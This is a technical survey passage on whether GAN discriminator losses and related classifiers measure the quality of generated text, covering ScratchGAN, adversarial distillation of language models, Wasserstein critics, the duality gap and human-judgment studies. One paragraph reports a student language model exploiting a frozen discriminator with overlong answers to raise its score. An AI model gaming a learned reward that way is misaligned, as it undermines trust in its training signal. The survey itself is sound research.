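De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained ScratchGAN from random parameters using only the adversarial objective. They skipped maximum-likelihood pretraining to remove any doubt about how much the discriminator contributed.

Its discriminator is an LSTM that reads a sentence from left to right and, after each word, outputs the probability that the words so far come from a real sentence. This gives the generator a reward for every word. A score for complete sentences alone would be of little use early in training, when every sentence is obviously fake. The reward for the word at position $t$, and the total that the generator tries to increase from that position on, are

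$$r_t = 2D(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - 1, \qquad R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}\, r_s,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later words less weight. On news sentences the best value was 0.23, so a word's own reward counted for more than four times as much as the next one.

Large batches, of 512 sentences for news and 768 for Wikipedia text, made the policy gradient less noisy. When components were added one by one, the larger batch brought the biggest improvement. Regularising the discriminator with layer normalisation, dropout and weight decay also helped considerably. Each network received one update per step, but at very different learning rates. On news, the discriminator's rate was about 100 times the generator's.

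The samples went from random words to sentences that were mostly fluent over short stretches, though often ungrammatical or incoherent as a whole. Training was also stable. The news experiment was repeated with 50 random seeds, and no run diverged or suffered mode collapse. Adversarial training clearly worked here, so one might expect the discriminator's outputs to show it.

In an appendix on negative results, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues report that they tried to follow training by checking whether the discriminator's probabilities were near 1 for real text and near 0 for generated text. They found this a poor guide because the discriminator seemed able to provide a good gradient signal even when its predictions were far from those targets, as long as it scored real and generated text differently.

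The mathematics of policy gradients helps to explain why the level of the scores matters so little. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)] = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = 0,$$

and adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. Suppose a discriminator gives three generated texts of equal length scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a reward of $2D-1$ for each text, both push the generator in the same direction with the same strength. The average loss on these texts is 0.71 for one discriminator and 0.23 for the other. The generator learns from differences between its own samples, while the loss also depends on the overall level of their scores.

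The researchers also tried judging each generator against a population of discriminators, and each discriminator against a population of generators. This makes the result less dependent on one opponent's weaknesses, but the measure failed when the population as a whole was not improving. If all the discriminators have stopped improving, a generator can do well against them without producing good text.

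Other experiments in the same appendix show that training depends heavily on the balance between the networks. Training worked with one or two discriminator updates per generator update but failed with five. A planned curriculum that replaced a simple discriminator with a more complex one partway through also failed. Neither ensembles of discriminators nor training against past versions helped. Discriminators that read sentences in both directions could work, but they tended to overfit and gave less useful feedback.

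In early experiments, the generator avoided both short and long sentences. An LSTM discriminator should easily have detected this, but it did not provide a useful enough signal until the researchers supplied each word's position as an extra input. Even then, the generator produced slightly too many short sentences. A discriminator may fail to learn a difference during training even when its architecture allows it to.

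The loss in this design is also not comparable with that of a SeqGAN discriminator, which scores only complete sentences. The previous section described a generator whose only fault is a 1% chance of a typing error in each word. For 20-word sentences from that generator, the optimal discriminator loss is 0.625 when only complete sentences are scored. If the discriminator scores every prefix, from the first word alone to all 20 words, the average optimal loss is about 0.657, because shorter prefixes contain fewer errors.

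De Masson d'Autume and colleagues chose their final model without using the discriminator. They trained for at least 100,000 generator steps, saved the model every 1,000, and kept the version whose samples were closest to held-out real text by Fréchet embedding distance, which compares the two sets of texts after converting each sentence into a vector. On news text, this distance was 0.54 for random words, 0.034 midway through one run, and 0.018 at the end of that run.

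### What happens when adversarial training begins

ScratchGAN never switches training methods. In text GANs that start with maximum likelihood, the switch to adversarial training is informative because the generator is the same just before and just after it. When the entropy of Caccia and colleagues' generator dropped at this point, its negative log-likelihood on held-out text also rose sharply, which means the generator was giving much lower probability to a good deal of what people write.

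This GAN was not particularly weak. Caccia and colleagues built it on SeqGAN, included several improvements from later papers as options, and ran 300 trials for each dataset to find the best combination. The best versions had the smallest learning rate and considerable maximum-likelihood pretraining, so they were among the versions that adversarial training had changed least. The researchers also found that most official implementations of earlier text GANs were prone to extreme mode collapse.

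They do not report what the discriminator's loss did at the switch, but it could plausibly have risen or fallen. If the generator moves towards high-scoring sentences faster than the discriminator can respond, the loss rises, as in the last row of the table above. If the discriminator keeps up, the narrower range of sentences makes generated text easier to recognise and the loss falls. The lower entropy could also be benign, if the generator dropped mainly its bad sentences. Caccia and colleagues left open whether adversarial training changes the learned distribution in a useful way or only reduces its entropy. This cannot be settled from the discriminator's loss, but held-out likelihood does show the lost variety immediately.

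### Discriminators built from large language models

The discriminators in early text GANs were small networks that learned about language only by separating real from generated text. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a method from Chi and colleagues, instead starts its discriminator from a pretrained language model. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, here GPT-5-Chat, whose answers are available but whose word probabilities are not. The discriminator begins as a copy of the student, with an added output that gives a whole answer a single score.

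It learns by comparing two answers to the same prompt, a teacher's answer $y_T$ and a student's answer $y_S$. Its objective is the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

which is low when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's. Here $D$ is an unrestricted score and not a probability. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing in the ordinary cross-entropy, but below that point the two losses do not match. Against generator A, the ideal Bradley-Terry loss is 0.347. Half the time the real sentence is one that A never writes, which makes the comparison certain, and the other half of the time there is nothing to distinguish the two. The cross-entropy for the same generator was 0.477. A lower Bradley-Terry loss than an older GAN's cross-entropy therefore says nothing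 about which generator is better.

The student's update depends even less on the level of the scores than ScratchGAN's does. For each prompt the student writes eight answers, and an algorithm called GRPO converts their scores $r_1,\dots,r_8$ into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, and answers with a negative $A_i$ become less probable. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 1 point above the average student answer and later 5 points above it, while the differences among the eight student answers stay the same. For a student answer with the average score, the discriminator's loss falls from 0.313 to 0.007. The values of $A_i$ do not change, so the student receives the same update.

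Chi and colleagues first trained the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, warming up the discriminator at the same time, and then ran two adversarial passes. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up removed the method's benefit. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test set without the warm-up, 50.8 with it, and 49.2 after ordinary training on the teacher's answers. GPT-4o, which may not be a fully reliable judge, produced these scores by rating each answer against one it had written itself, with 50 meaning parity.

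In a further experiment, Chi and colleagues froze a student after its warm-up, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then froze the discriminator and used it to train the student. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that departed strongly from the teacher's style. The teacher's answers on the main test set averaged 329 tokens. Nobody calculated the frozen discriminator's loss on the student's answers, but it would probably have risen as training failed, because the student was trained only to raise the score the discriminator gave it.

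When the discriminator kept learning, the same kind of student trained for thousands of steps without this happening. Its answers still did not fully match the teacher's. The selected 7-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens per answer on the main test set, compared with 345 before distillation and 320 after ordinary training on the teacher's answers. Continually updating the discriminator makes it harder to exploit but also makes its loss harder to interpret, because any change may come from either network.

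A larger discriminator did not help the student either:

| Student parameters | Discriminator parameters | Score on the main test set | Average score on three other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3 billion | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion | 7 billion | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | 14 billion | 50.5 | 49.9 |

The differences for the 7-billion-parameter student are too small to mean much. A larger network should be able to come closer to the ideal discriminator, but there is no sign here that this makes it a better source of rewards. As in the experiments of Fedus and colleagues, a discriminator suited to measuring the generator may not be the best one for training it.

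The loss can also fall sharply while a model gets better at its task. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* uses one 3-billion-parameter model as both generator and discriminator. The model writes new examples in the style of a training set, such as mathematics problems with solutions, and judges whether a given example is real or fake. Before training, it assigned real examples an average probability of 0.992 of being real, and its own examples 0.985. These averages imply a discriminator loss of at least 2.1, three times the chance level. After one iteration, the average was still above 0.9 for real examples but had dropped below 0.2 for generated ones. If every real example had scored exactly 0.9 and every generated one exactly 0.2, the loss would have been 0.16.

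Training nevertheless raised the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 68.0% to 72.7%, with gains on science questions and programming too. The loss was high at first because the discriminator classified almost everything as real, so it was little evidence of sample quality. Memorisation does not explain the later fall, because the discriminator scored real examples from the test set much like those from the training set. The researchers found no obvious pattern that distinguished the generated examples. They do not think the imbalance prevents useful training, because scores still varied among generated examples, and standardising them within a batch was enough for training. The results are evidence that a collapsing loss can accompany useful learning, but they do not show that the samples improved, because task accuracy is not the same as sample quality.

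### Training on old samples

In GAD, the discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers, so if the student stops making a certain mistake for a while, the discriminator may lose the ability to recognise it. Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each with its prompt, teacher answer and student answer. The pool covers about 16 steps of training and, once full, supplies half of every discriminator batch. The student still trains only on new answers.

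The pool also changes the discriminator's scores. In the earlier example, older answers shrank the gap between two types of answer from 2.77 to 2.01. A training loss on such mixed batches measures how well the discriminator separates the teacher from a blend of recent students. Ma and colleagues had to measure accuracy separately on fresh answers, just before each discriminator update, to learn about the current student.

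They report these measurements for one run of each method, over 748 updates:

| Accuracy on fresh answers | Latest answers only (GAD) | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Minimum | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

An ideal discriminator never has an expected accuracy below one half. Sampling error can push the measured accuracy slightly below that, but a clear dip means that the discriminator scores the current student's answers above the teacher's more often than not. This could happen because the student has begun producing answers that the discriminator scores wrongly. Such a dip is therefore a sign that the discriminator is out of date, not that the student's answers have become better than the teacher's.

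Three model judges also scored the students trained with the pool higher than those trained with GAD. The average difference over four test sets was 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge, and the students trained with the pool scored higher in all 24 individual comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers. Ma and colleagues trained each student with three random seeds per method.

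Smoother accuracy may not be what led to better answers. Each accuracy figure comes from a different student facing a different discriminator, so a smoother curve may reflect changes in either network, and the paper's appendix on discriminator diagnostics warns against separating the two. Mean accuracy was 0.009 higher with the method that produced the better students, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a confused discriminator were a sign of quality. With one run of each method, that difference is no evidence of a general rule. But in both runs the discriminators were right about 90% of the time while the students were improving on their starting points.

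To compare the discriminators, Ma and colleagues had both final versions score the same answers, eight for each of 128 prompts. The average rank correlation within a prompt was 0.803, so the discriminators largely agreed, but they ordered some answers differently, which would have affected the students' updates. Ma and colleagues do not claim that these differences explain the improvement in the final answers.

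Old samples are useful even without a discriminator. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected one answer per prompt from the student before any training. After a warm-up on the teacher's answers, they trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own early ones. When they replaced the early answers with newer ones partway through training, the results got worse. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the score on the main test set fell from 49.2 to 48.5 with a replacement at step 100, and to 47.8 with one at step 200. They attribute the drop to a weaker contrast, because the student's newer answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's.

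Chen and colleagues give a harsher account of the adversarial loop than Chi and colleagues do. They say that a discriminator that becomes too strong saturates the reward, one that is too weak gives uninformative feedback, and the resulting failures are hard to diagnose. This agrees with the ScratchGAN experience, but they report no discriminator losses or accuracies to support it. Their own method, SODA, matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, with an average lead of 0.9 points, and trained in about 4 hours instead of 40. The speed advantage is clear, but the lead in quality is less certain because they copied GAD's scores from Chi and colleagues, who generated answers differently. Chi and colleagues sampled the students' answers at a softmax temperature of 0.8, while the SODA students always chose the most probable next word.

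None of these studies of language models reports a correlation between the discriminator's accuracy or loss and judged quality across the checkpoints of a run. Ma and colleagues report accuracy over the course of training, but not judged scores. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* plots discriminator scores and task accuracy over a few iterations, without relating them statistically. Chi and colleagues come closest to having the necessary data. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and, for each experiment, selected the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. They did not use the discriminator's loss in the selection, and they do not report it for those checkpoints.

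## Classifiers and critics redesigned to serve as measures

The discriminator loss fails as a measure of sample quality because even an ideal discriminator's loss saturates on long texts, and because the discriminator in a training run is far from ideal and keeps changing. A Wasserstein critic addresses saturation by measuring a different distance. Other methods keep the usual loss or accuracy but compute it with a new network trained against a fixed generator.

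### The Wasserstein critic

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move, so it requires a way to measure how far apart two texts are. Suppose we use the smallest number of words we must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. In the earlier example of news reports with one typing error each, every report is one replacement away from a correct one, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. For 500-word reports made of random words, the distance is in the hundreds, although an ideal discriminator's loss is 0 in both cases.

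The distance also behaves better as texts get longer. Here is the earlier generator that makes a typing error in 1% of its words:

| Length of text | Optimal discriminator loss | Wasserstein distance, in word edits | Distance per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 100 words | 0.397 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 500 words | 0.020 | 5 | 0.01 |

Nobody can search every way of moving probability between two distributions of sentences. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, therefore used an equivalent form of the distance:

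$$W(p,q) = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)].$$

The maximum is over all functions $f$ whose value changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between two inputs. A network that learns such a function is called a critic. It can give a text any number as a score, whereas a discriminator gives a probability. In the typing-error example, the best critic deducts one point for every misspelt word. Real texts then average 0 and generated 20-word texts average −0.2. The difference of 0.2 equals the distance in the table.

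To keep the critic's output from changing too steeply, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each of the critic's parameters to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update. They updated the critic five times for each generator update. Clipping limits the steepness to an unknown number $K$, so the critic estimates $K$ times the distance.

In tests with two different generators on photographs of bedrooms, the estimate fell as the images improved. In a third run, with learning rates so high that training failed, neither the estimate nor the images changed. The evidence is curves of the estimate printed next to samples, with image quality judged by eye.

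An ordinary discriminator was a much worse measure in the same setting. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted $\log 2 - L$, the lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This bound rose or stayed constant while one generator's images improved. It was often close to its maximum, so the discriminator's loss was close to 0. At that loss, some generators produced meaningful images and others had collapsed to a single nonsensical one.

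"Wasserstein GAN" does not propose the critic's loss for comparing models. The loss estimates the Wasserstein distance scaled by a factor $K$ that depends on the critic's architecture, so two critics could have losses of 2 and 6 for the same generator. A critic of limited size also underestimates the distance, by an amount that is hard to determine.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* replaced clipping with the gradient penalty described in the previous section, which pushes the critic's steepness towards 1. On toy data, clipped critics had learned very simple functions that missed much of the data's shape, even when trained to their optimum. The penalised critic's loss still converged as training on bedroom images progressed. But when the critic was trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits, it overfit, and the estimated distance rose on the training digits while it fell on held-out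 ones. Once this happens, according to the paper, the loss may no longer correlate with sample quality.

The character-level text generator in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* learned from news sentences cut to 32 characters. It output the most probable character at each position. The results, such as "In the bankaway of smarling the", mix real words with many misspellings, probably because the network chooses each character independently. *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training* (2017) therefore used the same objective with recurrent networks. The loss curves in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* are for images only, so they are no evidence that the critic's loss tracks text quality.

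The experiment also compared texts position by position instead of using edit distance. For two printed sentences that differ in $n$ positions, the distance is $\sqrt{2n}$, so one wrong letter gives 1.4 and 32 wrong letters give 8. If a sentence loses its first letter, all the others move one place to the left and the distance is again close to 8, so a dropped letter can be almost as bad as random characters by this measure.

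A real critic may penalize such a sentence less, but then it is not measuring the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) argues that this happens with images. The loss in good Wasserstein GANs typically does not approximate the distance well, and the paper presents evidence that the generators are good because of this, since a pixel-by-pixel distance does not match what people see. A closer approximation is also hard to get. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) notes that a critic can rarely be trained to convergence and would overfit the training set if it were.

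For text generated word by word, there is one brief negative result. While developing ScratchGAN, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried a Wasserstein loss on the generator's logits, the raw scores it converts into word probabilities. They trained with a straight-through gradient, which treats the choice of a word as if it were a smooth operation. Neither this nor a generator that produced word vectors directly worked. The approximate gradient may be at fault rather than the Wasserstein distance, but the evidence for using the critic's loss as a measure still comes only from images.

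### The duality gap and the minimax loss

Grnarova and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and changed the opponent. If $L(D,G)$ is the loss of discriminator $D$ against generator $G$, their duality gap is

$$\mathrm{DG}(D,G) = \max_{G'} L(D,G') - \min_{D'} L(D',G).$$

The first term is the highest loss the current discriminator could have against any generator, and the second is the lowest loss any discriminator could have against the current generator. The loss in the training log lies between the two, so the gap is never negative. It is 0 only if neither network could do better by changing alone.

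With networks of unlimited size, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Any discriminator would have a loss of at least $\log 2$ against a generator that reproduced real text exactly, so the first term is at least $\log 2$. The second term is $\log 2 - \mathrm{JSD}$.

Grnarova and colleagues call the second term alone, with its sign reversed, the minimax loss. It depends only on the generator, while the gap depends on both networks. Generator A from the earlier sections produces two of four equally common sentences. If its current discriminator outputs one half for every sentence, the gap is 0.216, which equals the divergence. If the discriminator is the overconfident one, which always outputs 0.05 or 0.95, the gap is 1.78. The lowest achievable loss is 0.477 in both cases.

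To estimate both quantities without bias, they divide the data into three parts:

1. The GAN trains on the first part.
2. The program freezes the generator and trains a discriminator against it on the second part. For the gap, it also freezes the current discriminator and trains a new generator against that.
3. It computes the losses on the third part.

Training these opponents from scratch would be slow, so the program starts from copies of the current networks and trains them for a fixed number of steps. In one comparison, the minimax loss took 7 seconds to compute and the gap took 27. But a copy trained for only a few more steps may keep some of the weaknesses of the discriminator it came from.

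On images, the measures revealed failures that are hard to see in the ordinary losses. When a GAN trained on handwritten digits came to produce only one digit, the gap was flat, which would normally suggest convergence, but it stayed above 0. Grnarova and colleagues also compared four GANs on small photographs, and the gap and the minimax loss ranked them in the same order as two standard image metrics did. For each GAN, they correlated both measures with one of these metrics, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares real and generated images by their features in a pretrained network. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.94 for the minimax loss. They were about as high for the gap on three of the GANs, but only 0.32 on the one without regularisation. The researchers suggest that its generator may have been improving while its discriminator was getting worse. The minimax loss is the safer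 choice for judging samples, and it needs only the generator's output.

They also tested both measures on text, using SeqGAN. Over about 35 passes through the data, they compared the measures with two likelihood scores: how probable the samples were under an artificial source of text, and how well the generator predicted test data. Both measures correlated well with both scores and identified the best point to stop training. This is encouraging because the ordinary discriminator loss does not provide such a stopping rule. But they tested only one GAN and compared the measures with likelihoods, which can diverge from sample quality.

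### Fresh classifiers and adversarial success

Unlike the minimax loss, a test with a fresh classifier starts from new parameters and lets the experimenter choose the architecture. The basic procedure is Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier two-sample test, which Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Distributional Discrepancy*. It takes equal numbers of examples from two sources, labels them by source, trains a classifier on most of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy near 50% is consistent with both sets having the same distribution.

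If the sources are identical, a classifier's accuracy on $n$ held-out texts varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so accuracy should be closer to 0.5 on larger test sets. For 10,000 texts the standard deviation is half a percentage point, and an accuracy of 52% would be very strong evidence that the sources differ. The difference could still be small or unimportant to a reader. An accuracy of 50% could mean either that the sources are identical or that the classifier is poor.

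Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, took this ambiguity seriously. They trained a dialogue system adversarially, then trained a separate evaluator to tell its replies from human ones. They define adversarial success as 1 minus the evaluator's accuracy, so a perfect dialogue system scores 0.5. (They credit Bowman and colleagues with the original idea of evaluating generated sentences this way.) To check the evaluator, they gave it four tasks for which the right result is known in advance:

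| Examples labelled "human" | Examples labelled "machine" | Accuracy of a sound evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Other human dialogues | 50% |
| Machine dialogues | Other machine dialogues | 50% |
| Human dialogues | Dialogues made of random utterances | 100% |
| Human dialogues | The same kind of dialogues, with each reply replaced by the utterance that came after it | 100% |

The first two tasks test whether an evaluator finds differences where there are none, and the other two test whether it misses obvious differences. The evaluator reliability error is the average of the errors on all four tasks.

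The weakest of the four evaluators tested, which looked only at which words occurred, had an error of 0.232, and the best had an error of 0.152. The paper's main results use a neural evaluator with an error of 0.193. An evaluator that guesses at random would have an error of 0.25, because it automatically gets the first two tasks right and is off by 0.5 on each of the other two. If the neural evaluator also got the first two right, its accuracy on the other two averaged only about 61%.

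That matters for reading the scores it produced:

| System | Adversarial success | Accuracy at telling its replies from random human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Maximum likelihood, most probable word each time | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Maximum likelihood, random sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, a reward for every word | 0.098 | 0.952 |

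Random sampling won by a wide margin, although its replies were sometimes incoherent, irrelevant or ungrammatical. When asked "how long have you had this falling sickness?", the ordinary model answered that it was not a doctor. With random sampling, the same model answered "well everything you did was totally untrue". The second answer makes less sense, but human dialogue contains varied and specific lines like it. Beam search, which looks for the most probable whole reply, tends to produce dull, generic answers, and a classifier can learn to recognise those even when each one is acceptable.

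Li and colleagues added the last column of the table to expose this. It gives the accuracy of a classifier that tries to tell a system's replies from randomly chosen human replies. The low score for random sampling suggests that its replies were often as unrelated to the conversation as the random ones. A low score is a warning sign, but a high score does not prove that replies are relevant. Beam search scores 0.942, possibly just because its replies are dull.

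### Distributional discrepancy

The two-sample test asks only whether two sources differ. Cai and colleagues turned the accuracy into a measure of how much they differ, which they call the distributional discrepancy:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

Statisticians know it as the total variation distance. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. An ideal classifier labels a text "real" whenever $p(x) \ge q(x)$, so on an equal mix its accuracy is

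$$a = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\big(p(x), q(x)\big) = \frac{1 + d}{2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d = 2a - 1.$$

A real classifier can at best match the ideal one, so its accuracy is a lower bound on the ideal classifier's accuracy, just as the loss gives a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unlike the loss, accuracy does not change when the classifier is overconfident.

To estimate $d$, Cai and colleagues trained a convolutional classifier with the same settings as SeqGAN's discriminator, on 300,000 real and 300,000 generated sentences. They trained it until accuracy on a validation set stopped improving, usually after 50 to 100 passes, and then measured its accuracy on 10,000 further sentences of each kind.

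In one experiment, the "real" text came from GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI that they had trained on news. Because GPT-2 assigns a probability to every sentence, they could compute the true discrepancy and compare it with the estimate. They evaluated ten maximum-likelihood models, five LSTMs and five GPT-2 models, trained on between 20% and 100% of the data. Four of them are shown here, with the accuracy that an ideal classifier would reach:

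| Generator | True discrepancy | Ideal accuracy | Measured accuracy | Estimated discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 20% of the data | 0.994 | 99.7% | 72.1% | 0.442 |
| GPT-2, 20% of the data | 0.991 | 99.6% | 69.1% | 0.381 |
| LSTM, all the data | 0.972 | 98.6% | 62.8% | 0.256 |
| GPT-2, all the data | 0.935 | 96.8% | 59.6% | 0.192 |

The measure captures less than half of the true discrepancy for every generator, but it ranks all ten correctly. It also spreads them out more than the true values do. The true values are all close to the maximum of 1, since two models can give the same sentence very different probabilities even if both produce good text. The classifier misses most of these differences and responds to the ones it can learn, which is similar to the argument that Wasserstein critics work because they are poor approximations.

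Cai and colleagues compared the rankings with those of three older metrics: the Fréchet embedding distance, BLEU and a language-model score. BLEU counts word sequences that the samples share with real text, and the language-model score is the probability that a model of real text assigns to the samples. The table shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, around 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

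| Measure | All ten generators, artificial source | Five LSTMs, real news | Five GPT-2 models, real news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional discrepancy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fréchet embedding distance | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Language-model score | 0.82 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

For real news, the correct ranking rests on the assumption that a model trained on more data is better. The perfect score on the artificial source was also partly luck. Two generators adjacent in the ranking had estimates of 0.289 and 0.287, but sampling error alone gives each estimate a standard deviation of about 0.007, so another test set could easily have reversed their order.

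The experiment also included no generator that had gained quality by giving up diversity, which is the case that matters most for text GANs. All ten were maximum-likelihood models that differed in architecture and amount of training data. The measure ranked them perfectly, but that does not show how it would score such a generator.

Researchers have since used the same approach to follow two text GANs through adversarial training on two benchmark datasets. The estimated discrepancy grew with more rounds of training. This agrees with the rise in SeqGAN's bits per character and the loss of entropy that Caccia and colleagues saw when adversarial training began. The estimate is only a lower bound, so the full discrepancy may not have grown. Adversarial training may instead have replaced differences the classifier could not detect with ones it could. It is hard to see either as progress for a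 method meant to make generated text harder to recognise.

### What a separate classifier fixes and what it does not

Training a separate classifier from scratch, by a fixed procedure, removes the main source of confusion in the training log. Each checkpoint gets a new classifier with the same architecture, amount of training data and stopping rule. The classifier has not been trained on the output of earlier generators, and testing it on held-out texts shows whether it has merely memorised its examples. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on fresh answers, but they used the discriminator from training rather than a separate classifier. Training a new classifier each time requires more computation. The procedure of Cai and colleagues takes 50 to 100 passes through 600,000 sentences for every generator, which is too slow for a checkpoint every 50 steps.

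The result still depends on the classifier. A larger network, or the same one trained on more sentences, might detect differences that the first missed, and might detect more of them for some generators than for others. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, and a ranking is more convincing if a second classifier of a different design produces the same one. Li and colleagues' control tasks are easy to add, particularly the comparison of human text with human text. If accuracy on that comparison is well above 50%, something is wrong with the data or the test.

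A single number also doesn't distinguish missing real sentences from writing nonsense. Generator A, which misses half of the real sentences, and generator B, which writes nonsense half of the time, both have a distributional discrepancy of 0.5. Their Wasserstein distances can also be equal. Both are 4 edits if all the sentences have eight words and share none with each other or with the nonsense.

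As with the loss, separate figures for real and generated text would distinguish A from B. Against A, an ideal classifier recognises every generated sentence but only half of the real ones, and the reverse is true against B. The pattern is less clear with an imperfect classifier, since a general tendency to answer "real" would shift errors from real sentences to generated ones. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report their main results separately for real and generated text.

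## Whether discriminators agree with human readers and model judges

Only a comparison with readers' judgments can show whether a classifier's accuracy reflects text quality, because the classifier can rely on differences that no reader would notice. Readers can be asked whether a person wrote a text or whether one text is better than another. Early studies mostly asked the first question, which is also the discriminator's task.

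### Twelve review generators and 900 readers

Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019), in *Judge the Judges*, compared people, classifiers and word-overlap metrics on the same generated product reviews. They trained eleven generators on Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films, and added a language model that Google had trained mainly on news as a check. A sound measure should not rank that model above the ones trained on reviews.

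They recruited 900 people online. Each person labelled 20 reviews as real or generated, and five people labelled each of the 3,600 reviews. Individual labels were right 66.6% of the time, and the majority vote of five was right 72.6% of the time. Individual readers recognised 79% of the real reviews but only 54% of the generated ones. Readers also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

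The seven classifiers ranged from naive Bayes, which counts words and short phrases, to an LSTM. Each learned from about 255,000 generated reviews from all twelve generators, mixed with real ones. Gârbacea and colleagues report that the best classifiers trained on a single generator's reviews produced similar rankings. The LSTM classified 77.6% of the full test set correctly.

A generator ranked higher when an evaluator recognised fewer of its reviews as generated. Every classifier's ranking was negatively correlated with the readers' ranking. Kendall's tau between the classifiers and the individual readers' votes ranged from −0.45 to −0.64. Tau was 0.76 for BLEU and 0.55 to 0.61 for the other three overlap metrics.

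The table shows how often the LSTM classifier recognised each generator's reviews. Self-BLEU measures the overlap among a generator's reviews, so a high value means low diversity.

| Generator | Reviews recognised by the LSTM classifier | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| MLE SeqGAN | 41% | 0.12 |
| Word-level LSTM, temperature 1.0 | 48% | 0.19 |
| SeqGAN | 50% | 0.14 |
| Scheduled sampling | 50% | 0.12 |
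| RankGAN | 66% | 0.12 |
| Google's language model | 85% | 0.17 |
| LeakGAN | 87% | 0.18 |
| Attention Attribute to Sequence | 90% | 0.50 |
| Word-level LSTM, temperature 0.7 | 93% | 0.48 |
| Gated Contexts to Sequences | 98% | 0.73 |
| Word-level LSTM, temperature 0.5 | 99% | 0.70 |
| Contexts to Sequences | 100% | 0.90 |

Reviews from Gated Contexts to Sequences, which generates text from product information, fooled readers the most, but the classifier detected 98% of them. Readers easily recognised the reviews from the four GANs.

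Gârbacea and colleagues note that the classifiers commonly ranked the GANs highest, and suggest that this is because GANs are trained to fool a classifier. The table only partly supports this. LeakGAN came seventh, and an ordinary LSTM at temperature 1.0 did about as well as SeqGAN. The name "MLE SeqGAN" also suggests that this generator is SeqGAN after only maximum-likelihood pretraining, although the paper lists it as adversarial. If so, adversarial training made the reviews easier to detect, because all seven classifiers caught SeqGAN more often than MLE SeqGAN.

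### Why a repetitive generator can fool readers

Diversity explains the disagreement better than adversarial training does. The three word-level LSTMs in the table are the same kind of model sampled at different temperatures. As the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.5, Self-BLEU rose from 0.19 to 0.70 and the classifier's success rate rose from 48% to 99%. Across all twelve generators, readers tended to mistake reviews for real ones more often when the reviews were less varied. The rank correlation between Self-BLEU and the readers' results had an absolute value of 0.88, which was stronger than the correlation for BLEU.

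Gârbacea and colleagues explain this by what each evaluator has seen. A reader saw ten generated reviews, drawn from twelve generators, without being told which came from the same one. A classifier had seen thousands from each. Two of the four samples printed for Contexts to Sequences contain the sentence "i love the characters and the story", which is unremarkable in a single book review. If one in 1,000 real reviews contained it but half of a generator's reviews did, an ideal discriminator that checked only for this sentence would give a review containing it a 0.2% probability of being real.

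The LSTM classifier could detect generated text even when the generator's output was varied. LeakGAN and Google's model both had varied output, and the classifier identified each more than 80% of the time. Google's model produced text about operating systems and commercial offices, so the classifier could have recognized it by subject matter alone.

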